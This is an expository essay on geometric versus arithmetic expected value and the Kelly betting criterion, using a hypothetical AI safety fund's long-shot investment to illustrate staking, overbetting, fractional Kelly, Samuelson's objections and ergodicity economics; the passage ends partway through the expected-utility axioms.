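# Geometric and arithmetic expected value for long-shot bets in AI strategy

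## Two ways to average a gamble, and the Kelly stake

The arithmetic average and the geometric average are two ways to summarize an uncertain plan as a single number for ranking it against other plans. The arithmetic average, usually called expected value, is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The geometric average is the product of the possible results, each raised to the power of its probability. The two are nearly equal when a plan could only slightly change what the planner has, and they diverge when the planner could lose most of it. The difference often matters to people who fund work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, because many of their options are long shots, plans that will probably fail but would bring large gains if they succeeded.

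Suppose a safety fund has $10 million and can invest any amount in a young company that builds tools for inspecting AI models. The fund's managers estimate the company's chance of success at 1%. Each dollar invested earns a profit of $1,000 if the company succeeds and is lost if it fails. The managers measure value in dollars, and their bankroll, the total against which they count gains and losses as proportions, is $10 million. They still have to decide how much to stake.

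Suppose the managers invest $1 million. Success would leave the fund with $1,010 million and failure would leave it with $9 million. The expected value is 0.01 × 1,010 + 0.99 × 9, or about $19 million, nearly double the $10 million they started with. The geometric expectation is 1,010^0.01 × 9^0.99, or about $9.4 million, which is less than they started with, so by this measure they would do better not to invest.

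### The two formulas

Let a plan have possible results x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that sum to 1. The arithmetic expected value is

A = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

and the geometric expectation is

G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ.

G is the product of the results, each raised to the power of its probability. With two equally likely results, each exponent is one half, so G is the square root of the two results multiplied together.

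The standard illustration is a coin that Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, applied to a starting dollar. Heads turns the dollar into $1.50 and tails turns it into 60 cents. Then

A = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05

G = 1.5^0.5 × 0.6^0.5 = √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

This bet raises the expected value by 5% but lowers the geometric expectation by about 5%, so someone who goes by expected value would take it and someone who goes by the geometric expectation would not.

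Both numbers are correct, but they describe different situations. If many people toss once each and pool the proceeds, the pool comes to about $1.05 per person. If one person tosses repeatedly and bets the whole sum each time, a head and a tail together leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the money, in either order. Heads and tails come up about equally often in a long run, so that player's money shrinks by roughly 5% a toss. Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, shows that in general G divided by the starting bankroll equals the growth rate, the factor by which a long run of identical proportional bets multiplies the bankroll per round. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, uses the same quantity as a test, accepting a bet only if the product of the factors by which it might multiply one's wealth, each raised to the power of its probability, exceeds 1. People disagree about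 whether a fact about long runs should settle a decision that someone makes once.

### Why a logarithm appears

Taking the logarithm of G turns the product into a sum and the exponents into ordinary weights:

ln G = p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + … + pₙ ln xₙ.

The right-hand side is the expected logarithm of the result. A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the plan with the largest G always has the largest expected logarithm. For the coin, ln 1.5 is about 0.405 and ln 0.6 is about −0.511. Their average is −0.053, and the number with that logarithm is again 0.949. Large losses weigh so heavily in G because, on a logarithmic scale, each doubling counts the same and a halving cancels a doubling.

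The equivalence holds only when every possible result is above zero. If a result of zero has any positive probability, G is zero, because one zero factor makes the whole product zero, and its logarithm has no finite value. For a bankroll, zero means ruin, because no further bets are possible. However large the winnings in the other outcomes, G remains zero.

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), Daniel Bernoulli observed that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man. He assumed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which integrates to logarithmic utility. His rule for pricing a risk is the formula for G in words, with the starting fortune subtracted at the end.

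Bernoulli's examples show how much the value of a gamble depends on the bankroll. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin at even money will end with 50 or 150. The geometric expectation is √(50 × 150), under 87 ducats, so by this rule a fair game costs the player more than 13. A player with 200 ducats who makes the same bet loses only about 6. In another example, a merchant named Caius has a cargo worth 10,000 rubles at sea and a 5% chance of losing it. Insurance costs 800 rubles against an expected loss of 500, so a merchant who counted only expected value would never buy it. Bernoulli calculated that Caius should buy it only if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles.

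### Why the geometric average is never the larger

The curve of the logarithm bends downward, so it never rises above any of its tangent lines. The tangent at the point A gives, for every positive x,

ln x ≤ ln A + x/A − 1.

Now average both sides over the possible results. The left side becomes ln G. On the right, x averages to A, so x/A averages to 1 and cancels the −1, which leaves ln A. Hence G ≤ A, and the two are equal only when every possible result is the same, that is, when there is no gamble. (If one of the results is zero, G is zero and the inequality is obvious.)

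If a gamble has two equally likely results, m + s and m − s, its arithmetic mean A is m and its geometric mean G is √(m² − s²). For the coin, m is 1.05 and s is 0.45. Increasing s lowers G but doesn't change A.

As Harwood points out, any gamble that beats a sure sum by geometric expectation therefore beats it by expected value too, but the reverse often fails. For small bets, the choice of average also makes little difference. If the safety fund puts in $1,000, its expected value rises by $9,010 and its geometric expectation by about $8,500. Bernoulli had already noted that the usual expected-value rule is nearly right when a fortune is very large compared with the greatest possible gain. A long shot may not meet that condition, because its prize can be many times the bankroll even when the stake is a tiny part of it. The two averages then diverge even though little money is at risk.

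### Deriving the stake

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over an unreliable wire before the bookmakers do, and asked what share of his capital he should bet each time to make it grow as fast as possible. The answer became the Kelly criterion. Kelly's reason for using a logarithm differed from Bernoulli's. He used it because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and said the choice had nothing to do with how the gambler values money.

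Let p be the chance of winning and b the net odds, meaning the profit on each unit staked. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of the bankroll multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. The geometric expectation, as a multiple of the starting bankroll, is

G(f) = (1 + bf)^p × (1 − f)^(1 − p),

and its logarithm is

ln G(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the best stake a slightly larger bet neither helps nor hurts, so the slope of this expression is zero:

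pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Cross-multiplying gives pb − pbf = 1 − p + bf − pbf. The term pbf cancels from both sides, and what remains is the Kelly stake:

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

ln G(f) curves downward everywhere, so this is its only peak. When the formula gives a negative number, the bet is unfavourable and the right stake is zero. The formula can also be written as the expected profit per unit staked, bp − (1 − p), divided by b, which gamblers remember as "edge over odds".

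A risk-neutral bettor, by contrast, values every extra dollar equally. The expected bankroll after the bet is 1 + f × [bp − (1 − p)], which is a straight line in f. If the bracketed term is positive, the expected bankroll is highest at f = 1, so a risk-neutral bettor stakes everything on any favourable bet, however small the edge.

| Bet | Expected value if one stakes everything | Chance of ending with nothing | Kelly stake | Geometric expectation at the Kelly stake |
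|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance, even money | 1.2 | 40% | 20% | 1.020 |
| Fair coin, 10 to 1 | 5.5 | 50% | 45% | 1.739 |
| 1% chance, 1,000 to 1 | 10.01 | 99% | 0.901% | 1.014 |

(The expected values and geometric expectations are multiples of the starting bankroll.)

With a 60% chance at even money, the formula gives a stake of 0.6 − 0.4/1 = 20% of the bankroll, which then grows by about 2% a round. A bettor who stakes everything each time has a higher expected value, 1.2 times the bankroll after one round and about 6.2 times after ten. But the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6%. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Ben Lynn recounts an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people with financial or quantitative training and let them bet on this coin for half an hour, with winnings capped at $250. By Lynn's account, about 95% of the players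 should have reached the cap with the Kelly stake, but only 21% did, and 28% went bust.

A fair coin that pays 10 to 1 is a far better bet, and the Kelly stake rises to 0.5 − 0.5/10 = 45% of the bankroll. Staking the whole bankroll would bring the expected value to 5.5 times the starting sum, against about 3 times at the Kelly stake, but with an even chance of losing everything.

The last row of the table shows the bet on the safety fund's company. It has the highest expected return in the table but by far the smallest Kelly stake, 0.01 − 0.99/1,000, which is just over 0.9% of the bankroll, or about $90,000 out of $10 million. Risk-neutral managers would invest all $10 million, for an expected value of about $100 million and a 99% chance of wiping out the fund.

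### The ceiling at p

The formula subtracts (1 − p)/b from p. That quantity is positive for any uncertain bet with finite odds, so the Kelly stake is always below the probability of winning. Better odds move the stake closer to p. If the company promised a million to one instead of a thousand to one, the bet's expected return would rise about a thousandfold, but the fund's stake would rise only from 0.90% to just under 1.00%.

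When b is very large, increasing it further makes the bet more attractive but gives the bettor almost no reason to stake more. A winner's wealth is then almost exactly b × f times the old bankroll, so G is close to b^p × f^p × (1 − f)^(1 − p). The factor b^p is the same for every stake, so the best f is close to the value that maximizes f^p × (1 − f)^(1 − p), which is f = p.

### When one can bet on every outcome

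The odds drop out entirely in another case that Kelly worked through, a race in which the gambler can back every runner and the bookmaker takes no cut. Let aᵢ be the share of the bankroll on runner i and oᵢ the total return per dollar if that runner wins, with the original dollar included. The gambler's wealth after runner i wins is aᵢoᵢ times the old bankroll, and

ln G = Σ pᵢ ln aᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln oᵢ.

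The gambler controls only the first sum. Moving a dollar from one runner to another stops helping once pᵢ/aᵢ is equal for all of them. Since the shares and the probabilities each sum to 1, that means aᵢ = pᵢ, so the gambler divides the bankroll in proportion to the probabilities. In Kelly's words, the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets".

Three horses have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning and return $2, $3 and $6 per dollar bet. A risk-neutral gambler puts everything on the outsider, which has the highest expected return (0.2 × 6 = $1.20 per dollar), and has an 80% chance of losing it all. A proportional bettor puts 50%, 30% and 20% of the bankroll on the three horses and ends with 1.0, 0.9 or 1.2 times the starting amount, depending on which wins, so G is about 1.005. The bet on the middle horse has an expected return of only 90 cents per dollar, but it covers the case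 in which the other two lose.

The single-bet formula is equivalent to the same rule. When the bookmaker takes no cut, keeping a dollar has the same effect as spreading it across all the outcomes so that it comes back whichever one occurs. Someone with a 60% chance of heads at even money could put 60% of the bankroll on heads and 40% on tails. The bet on tails cancels 40 points of the bet on heads, leaving a net bet of 20% on heads, which is the Kelly stake. The stake can't exceed p, the probability of winning, because p is the full share that belongs on winning and the money held back already covers part of it. When the bookmaker does take a cut, cancelling bets lose money, so a Kelly gambler has to hold some cash and bet only on outcomes with good enough odds.

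### Betting too much, and fractional Kelly

Betting more than the Kelly stake, or overbetting, adds risk and lowers growth. If the stake is large enough, repeated betting shrinks the bankroll toward zero even though every bet has a positive expected value. This happens with the coin that adds 50% or removes 40%, where the player stakes the whole bankroll on each toss. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives a version of the formula for bets that lose only part of the stake, and for this coin it yields a stake of 25%. At that size the bankroll grows by about 0.6% a toss instead of shrinking by 5%. In Thorp's own example, a 53% chance at even money, the best stake is 6% and growth falls to zero at about 12%. For the safety fund's 1% long shot, growth falls to zero at a stake of about 3.6%. A 5% stake would raise the fund's expected value by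 45% but lower its geometric expectation by about 1%.

This assumes that the bettor knows p, which hardly anyone does with long shots. Suppose the managers stake 0.9% because they believe the company's chance is 1%. If the true chance is below about 0.4%, they are overbetting enough to shrink the fund over a run of such bets, although the investment still has a positive expected value at any chance above 0.1%. Many practitioners therefore use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed part of the Kelly stake, often half. Thorp calculates, for bets small enough to treat wealth as changing smoothly, that half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting capital from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8. That is a good trade for most people, and he reports that most gamblers prefer it.

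Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give a reason to bet less than the full Kelly stake besides discomfort with risk. They prove that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly stake is identical to staking the full Kelly amount for a weighted average of one's own probability and the market's, with weights λ and 1 − λ. The market's probability is the chance at which the bet would be fair, which is 1/(1 + b) at odds of b to 1, or about 0.1% at 1,000 to 1. Managers who put the company's chance at 1% and bet half the Kelly stake, about $45,000, therefore bet the same amount as managers who put it at 0.55% and bet the full Kelly stake.

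## Does repeating a bet make the geometric average the right target?

The usual defence of the geometric average is that life involves many bets, so a planner should choose the stake that does best over a long run of them. An example with ten coin tosses shows why this argument is appealing and where it is incomplete.

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. One player bets everything she has on heads at each toss. A second player bets the Kelly fraction, which is 20% of her current money.

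After ten tosses the all-in player has, on average, about 6.2 times her starting money, but she has a 0.6% chance of getting ten heads and is broke otherwise. The Kelly player's money grows by 4% per toss on average (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04), so her expected result is 1.04^10, or about 1.48 times the start. Her typical result, with six heads and four tails, is 1.2^6 × 0.8^4, or about 1.22 times the start. Her best possible result, with ten heads, is 1.2^10, or about 6.2 times the start, which equals the all-in player's average. The Kelly player still ends up richer 99.4% of the time, because a single tail leaves the all-in player with nothing.

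The two players' results don't converge with more tosses. After 100 tosses, the all-in player's expected result is about 83 million times her starting money, but her chance of having any money left is less than one in a billion trillion. The Kelly player's expected result is about 50 times her starting money, and her typical result is about 7.5 times.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

After N even-money bets with W wins and L losses, a player who always stakes the fraction f has multiplied her money by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. The logarithm of that number is W ln(1 + f) + L ln(1 − f). By the law of large numbers, W/N approaches the probability of winning as N grows, so the average logarithm per bet approaches the expected logarithm for a single bet. If two players stake different fractions on the same bets, the expected gap between the logarithms of their fortunes grows in proportion to N,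 while the random variation in that gap grows only in proportion to the square root of N. Kelly concluded that, with probability one, the player with the best fraction will eventually get ahead of a player with any other fraction and stay ahead.

This argument holds only if the bets are independent, the odds are known, money is infinitely divisible, players reinvest all their winnings and the game never ends. It also covers only rivals who always bet a fixed fraction of their money. Kelly said so, and he conceded that if the game stopped after N bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

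He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This man should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and in the long run he will almost surely get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. His gains add up instead of compounding. The same law of large numbers therefore favours the arithmetic average when gains add and the geometric average when they multiply.

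In 1961 Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to rivals who may change their stakes in response to anything that has happened so far. He kept the independent, identical rounds and the divisible money, and he proved several things about the strategy that maximizes the expected logarithm in every round:

- The ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly fortune settles down to a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1. If the rival never goes all the way to zero but her shortfalls in expected logarithmic growth add up to infinity, the Kelly fortune ends up infinitely larger than hers.
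- In a favourable game, and under a technical condition on the possible returns, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a target as the target grows without limit. For a finite target another strategy may be faster, but only by a number of rounds that stays below a fixed bound however large the target is.
- With a favourable coin and a deadline, the Kelly player's chance of reaching a given sum in time approaches the best achievable chance as the number of tosses grows.

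These results all concern limits. For finite targets, Breiman only conjectured that the fastest method is to bet the Kelly stake up to some threshold and then bet just enough to reach the target in one win. *How Not to Win a Million Dollars* (Hayes, 2011) gave a counterexample fifty years later.

The result about ratios is easy to check for the 60% coin, and there it holds after any number of tosses. If a rival stakes a fraction g while the Kelly player stakes 20%, the expected ratio of their fortunes after one toss is

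0.6 × (1 + g)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − g)/0.8 = (1 + g)/2 + (1 − g)/2 = 1.

The average ratio is 1 for every g, so no rival has more than a 1-in-k chance of finishing with at least k times the Kelly player's money. The all-in player reaches this bound exactly, since ten heads leave her with about 165 times as much as the Kelly player, and her chance of ten heads is about 1 in 165. Her expected fortune is still four times the Kelly player's. The average ratio doesn't reflect this because it divides by the Kelly player's fortune, which is largest in the one case where the all-in player wins.

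*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports that the long run can be quite long for risky ventures, though moderate when risk is low. On the 60% coin, a Kelly player needs roughly 1,050 tosses to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much. Long shots take even longer to pay off. If the safety fund could repeat its investment, with a 1% chance of winning at 1,000 to 1, and always bet the Kelly stake, it would more likely than not go the first 68 rounds without a win and be behind the whole time.

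### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorems but rejected the advice people drew from them. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he warned that being "virtually certain to gain" is not a sufficient reason to accept a long series of bets, because the improbable loss would be very great. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he applied this warning to the Kelly rule. He agreed that it becomes virtually certain that the Kelly investor ends up with more wealth. But he argued that this doesn't make the Kelly stake best for any finite number of rounds, or even a good approximation to the best as the rounds increase.

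His counterexample was a person who values money on a power scale, x^γ/γ, where γ is any number below 1 other than zero. The square root of wealth is such a scale (γ = ½), and so is minus one over wealth (γ = −1). For an even-money bet, the stake that maximizes the expected value of this scale satisfies

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − γ)).

With the 60% coin, the square-root scale gives a right-hand side of 1.5² = 2.25 and a stake of 38.5%. Setting γ to zero gives 1.5 and the Kelly stake of 20%.

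| What the player wants to maximize on average | Best stake each toss | Expected result after ten tosses | Median result after ten tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 100% | 6.19 | 0 |
| Square root of money | 38.5% | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Logarithm of money | 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Minus one over money | 10.1% | 1.22 | 1.16 |

(Results are multiples of the starting money.)

The square-root player knows that the Kelly player will almost surely pull ahead of her. She still prefers her own stake because it gives her a higher expected square root of wealth, and this advantage grows with repetition. After 100 tosses, her expected square root of wealth is about 7.1 times its starting value, compared with about 4.4 times at the Kelly stake.

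Samuelson's best-known restatement is *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), which he wrote in words of one syllable. He grants that someone who maximizes the average logarithm will beat him with a probability that approaches one, but replies that he is acting on his own tastes for risk. Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin*, sides with Samuelson, arguing that the Kelly rule maximizes a person's utility only if that utility is logarithmic, and that most people's probably isn't.

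Practitioners have mostly answered that Samuelson was right but that his objections matter little in practice. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, calls the objections theoretically correct and defends the Kelly rule by its record with investors. He also supplies some of the best evidence for caution. In a simulation he ran with Donald Hausch, a bettor started with $1,000 and made 700 independent bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median Kelly bettor finished with about $17,000, and 166 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest was left with $18. Half Kelly cut the number who failed to finish ahead to 46 and raised the worst result to $145, but it lowered the median to about $8,000. The Kelly rule's "almost surely" guarantee holds only in the limit, and after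 700 favorable bets, a long run by most standards, 13% of full Kelly bettors still had no profit.

### Other routes to the logarithm

One possible reply to Samuelson's objection is that some argument might recommend the Kelly stake to people whose values are not logarithmic. The decision theorist Abram Demski examined the candidate arguments in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021) and ended up less convinced than when he started.

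The crudest of them is that expected value is right for one bet and Kelly for many. If the bets are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so a player who wants the most money on average at the end should still maximize the average at every step, which means staking everything each time. Demski concludes that anyone who finds this crazy for a hundred bets can't have wanted to maximize expected money in a single bet either.

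A better argument is based on typical results. Kelly's derivation in effect assumes that heads and tails come up in exactly their expected proportions. Demski imagines 100 tosses of a fair coin that returns three times the wager on heads, for which the Kelly stake is a quarter of the bankroll. A player who starts with $100 and stakes half her money each time doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so she ends with $100 if there are 50 of each. She ends with $400 after 51 heads and $25 after 49, and each of those results is nearly as likely as an even split. The average of the two is $212.50, more than twice what she gets from an even split. Although the proportion of heads converges to one half over many tosses, the number of heads does not converge to half the number of tosses, and each extra head in place of a tail quadruples her final bankroll.

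One can instead choose to maximize the median, or any other fixed percentile, and over a long run of bets that does lead to the Kelly stake. Demski objects that hardly anyone would accept this principle elsewhere. A person who maximizes the median doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. A person who maximizes the 2nd percentile would be indifferent between any two plans that both carried an unavoidable 10% chance of the worst possible disaster. It would be odd to adopt such a rule only for the case where it happens to give a sensible-looking stake.

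He had put more hope in a subtler idea. Future bets change what money is worth today. Someone who needs $5 for the bus and has $2.50 holds something of value if a stranger is about to offer double or nothing at even odds, because the $2.50 is now half a chance of a ride. Perhaps a long enough series of future bets would bend every cautious person's valuation of present money towards a logarithm, whatever they wanted at the end. Jan Mossin's work on investing over many periods, which Demski quotes, rules this out as a general claim. A square-root investor who faces n independent rounds wants to maximize

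E[√(R₁R₂…Rₙ)] = E[√R₁] × E[√R₂] × … × E[√Rₙ],

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the factors by which her money changes. Each term on the right depends on one round only, so she makes the same choice with a thousand rounds to go as with one. Mossin showed that logarithmic and power scales are the only ones that allow this kind of short-sighted planning. That is a narrow class, but a single scale that never drifts towards the logarithm is enough to break the argument.

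The last candidate is an argument from competition, which Demski concedes doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. According to this argument, no rival can beat a Kelly bettor more than half the time. That is not quite true as stated, because on a single toss of the 60% coin, someone who stakes 21% beats the Kelly bettor whenever heads comes up. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, who proved the theorem behind the argument, dealt with such cases by letting each player first swap the starting money for a random amount with the same average. With that change, it is a good argument for a fund manager who wants to finish above other fund managers, but it gives little reason to follow the Kelly rule to someone who is not in a contest. Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, relies on it, among other results from Cover's work, to call the Kelly rule the uniquely optimal way to invest.

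Demski was replying to *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, by the pseudonymous writer SimonM (2021). SimonM accepts that the Kelly stake maximizes expected logarithmic utility, but complains that people fix on the utility function and forget about compounding. Few people could write down their own utility function, but many know that they want a policy they can repeat without risking ruin, and the Kelly stake is a reasonable place to start looking for one. Demski agrees entirely with this part of the argument. He thinks it is an indirect way of discovering that one's values are closer to logarithmic than to linear, and he still calls Kelly a decent rule of thumb.

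### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters has made the most ambitious attempt to do without utility functions. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expected value, which is its average across all possible outcomes. Wealth in a compounding game is not ergodic. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, argues that many puzzles in economic theory disappear once economists distinguish these two averages. He traces the problem to Pascal and Fermat, who introduced expected value to work out how to divide a stake fairly, not to advise gamblers.

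Peters's alternative, which he calls ergodicity economics, is to maximize a measure of growth that has a stable average over time. When gains and losses multiply wealth, that measure is the change in the logarithm of wealth, and maximizing it gives the Kelly stake. When gains and losses add fixed sums, the measure is the change in wealth itself, so the person should maximize expected value. Kelly's gambler who reinvests is an example of the first case, and his gambler with a dollar a week is an example of the second.

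In an earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters grants that his formula is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. He claims to have a better reason for it, because the logarithm now comes from physics rather than psychology. Demski doubts that, since someone who decides to average the ratio of tomorrow's money to today's, rather than the difference, has already chosen the logarithm. The planner must also decide which endless series of repetitions a one-off situation belongs to, because real lives end and the literal time average of a dead person's wealth is not informative.

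A planner who cares only about long-run growth still has to choose how to measure it. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the expected logarithm of growth by its standard deviation, so that steadier growth scores higher. For an even-money bet on the 60% coin, the Kelly stake is 20%, but the best stake under this measure is zero.

Economists criticized the proposal. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied with *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* in the journal that had published Peters. The Tinbergen Institute, where two of them work, summarized the reply as showing that his work rests entirely on elementary errors. The economist John Kay, writing with Matthew Ford, makes the milder criticism that theories built on maximizing growth are not enough on their own to be full theories of decision-making. The critics are right on the main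 point. Expected utility theory never required time averages and expected values to agree. Under the theory, a person weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much she cares about it, and she can do that for a bet she will make only once. Peters is right, though, that an expected value can be a very poor forecast of what will happen to the person betting.

### Bets in sequence and bets in a pool

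Whether bets are made one after another with the same money or side by side with separate money matters more to a funder than the dispute over ergodicity. Suppose a player divides her whole bankroll equally among 100 separate 60% coins and tosses them all at once. Her expected result is 1.2 times her starting bankroll, the same as if she bet everything on one coin. But her chance of losing money is now only about 2%, and a Kelly player would willingly stake nearly the whole bankroll this way. Insurers rely on this effect, and can price each policy close to its expected cost because they hold so many.

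The effect is weaker for long shots, but still large. The Kelly stake in the safety fund's single company was 0.9% of the fund. If the fund could invest in 100 such companies at the same time, with independent chances of success, the stake with the highest geometric expectation would be about $60,000 in each, or 60% of the fund in total. The rest would stay uninvested because there is a 37% chance that all 100 companies fail.

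So a funder who follows the Kelly rule and one who maximizes expected value can end up with fairly similar portfolios if both have many independent options. But if all 100 companies rely on the same guess about how future AI systems will work, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where they always do, they amount to a single bet, and a fund following the Kelly rule should put 0.9% into the whole group.

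### How people bet

Two experiments bear on whether people follow any of this advice. In Haghani and Dewey's game with the 60% coin, players started with $25 and could win at most $250, and 28% went bust. Those players bet too much by both the Kelly standard and that of expected value over the whole game. Because money above $250 is worthless in the game, a player who wants the highest average payout should protect what she has and rely on the coin's edge. In a version with exactly 300 tosses, working backwards from the last toss shows that her best opening bet is about $2, well below the Kelly stake of $5. She would average $246.61, against $238.04 for a player who follows Kelly and trims any bet that would overshoot the cap. The only rule under which the players should have staked everything is to maximize the expected value of each toss without considering later ones.

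In the second experiment, from Copenhagen, Meder and colleagues (2021) tested Peters's theory directly. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* compared how people chose between gambles in two settings, one where the outcomes added or subtracted money and one where they multiplied the player's wealth.

To see why the settings should matter, suppose a player has $1,000 and can toss a fair coin that either adds $500 or removes $400. Peters and Gell-Mann's coin instead multiplies her money by 1.5 or 0.6. With either coin, she has $1,500 or $600 after the first toss. Over many tosses, however, the additive coin earns her an average of $50 a toss, as long as she doesn't run out of money, while the multiplicative coin shrinks her wealth. A player who wants growth should therefore accept the additive coin and refuse the multiplicative one, but a player who applies a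 single fixed utility function to one toss at a time should treat them alike.

The subjects' choices shifted in the direction Peters predicted, roughly matching logarithmic utility in the multiplicative setting and linear utility in the additive one. This counts against any theory in which each person has one fixed attitude to risk across gambles. It counts less against expected utility in general, because a person with logarithmic utility who looks ahead to the later tosses also has reason to take more risk when losses don't compound. And finding that people bet for growth in a laboratory doesn't show whether a charity or a government should.

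### Whether growth is what one wants

Kelly wrote that his theory applies where one can reinvest profits and vary the amount one bets. A funder's investment in a company can meet both conditions, but a research grant usually fails the first, because a successful grant produces knowledge or a safer system rather than money for the next grant. If the benefits of separate grants simply add up, the funder is closer to the man with a dollar a week to bet.

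The funder also has to decide what counts as the bankroll. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026) gives the example of an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, where the Kelly stake is half of one's wealth. If a young person includes future earnings worth a fifth of her savings in her wealth, the stake rises to 60% of her savings. If her future earnings exceed her savings, the stake rises to all of her savings. A foundation that expects large new donations is in a similar position.

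Once those matters are settled, the theorem holds: with independent bets, reinvested winnings and enough rounds, the Kelly bettor will end up ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. It doesn't follow that a bettor should want this. A player who stakes everything on each of ten tosses, knowing that she has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing, has made no arithmetic mistake if she cares about the average, though most people who see those odds find that they care about something else.

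## What is lost by averaging value geometrically

Funders value money for what it achieves, so a planner might instead average the goodness of the outcomes themselves, such as the number of people saved or the number alive. Harwood considers averaging this goodness geometrically. Under his rule, a person facing uncertain options chooses the one with the highest geometric expectation of whatever she cares about. He leaves open what makes an outcome good, and he explores the rule more than he advocates it.

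One of Harwood's examples applies Peters and Gell-Mann's coin to people. A wizard makes the million happy inhabitants of a planet choose between two curses. The first keeps the population at a million forever. Under the second, the wizard tosses a fair coin every generation, and the next generation is 50% larger after heads and 40% smaller after tails. Harwood assumes that all the lives are equally good and that nobody dies early when the population shrinks. After 100 generations, the expected population under the second curse is about 132 million, but a run with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves about 5,000 people. Someone who maximizes expected value picks the coin, while a geometric averager, who follows Harwood's rule, picks the steady million.

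### Is it just logarithmic utility?

The geometric expectation and the expected logarithm rank positive outcomes alike, so when all outcomes are positive, a geometric averager makes the same choices as an expected-value maximizer who thinks that goodness rises with the logarithm of population. But the geometric averager need not share that view of goodness.

Harwood resists this. He imagines two planners who agree on exactly how good every outcome would be. They always choose alike when they know what each option leads to, and differ only under uncertainty, because one averages the goodness arithmetically and the other geometrically. Harwood thinks it is wrong to describe this as a disagreement about how good the outcomes are. The logarithmic description also implies a doubtful claim, that saving a life is worth less when ten billion other people are alive than when nine billion are. And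 someone who already believes that goodness is the logarithm of wealth could still average that goodness geometrically. Harwood says it would be odd to insist that she is really maximizing the expected logarithm of the logarithm of her wealth.

The reply is a short proof. StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, considers every average of the form

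M = f⁻¹(p₁f(v₁) + p₂f(v₂) + … + pₙf(vₙ)),

where the v's are the values of the outcomes and f is any continuous, increasing function. If f(v) is v itself, M is the arithmetic average. The logarithm gives the geometric average and −1/v gives the harmonic one. Since f⁻¹ is also increasing, the option with the largest M is always the option with the largest sum inside the brackets, and that sum is an ordinary expected value on the new scale u = f(v). The translation works in the other direction too. As long as every outcome is worth more than zero, nobody could tell a geometric averager from an expected-utility maximizer by watching what she chooses.

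Whether this refutes Harwood depends on what "utility" means. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person's utility is by definition the scale whose expected value her choices maximize, so it makes no sense to average it in another way. Harwood uses the word for how good outcomes are, apart from anyone's attitude to risk. That idea is coherent, but his example of two planners doesn't establish it. The planners make the same choices between outcomes that are certain, which shows only that they rank the outcomes in the same order, and taking logarithms preserves that order. To agree that one outcome is twice as good as another, they need a way to measure goodness that doesn't involve gambles, such as counting equally good lives. Harwood's distinction is valid with that measure, because a planner can believe that two billion lives are exactly twice as good as one billion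 and still be cautious about gambling with them. Expected utility theory can still describe her cautious behaviour unless one of the outcomes is worth zero.

### The axiom that fails at zero

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four as requirements of rationality:

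- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when the same chance of ending up with C instead is added to both.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

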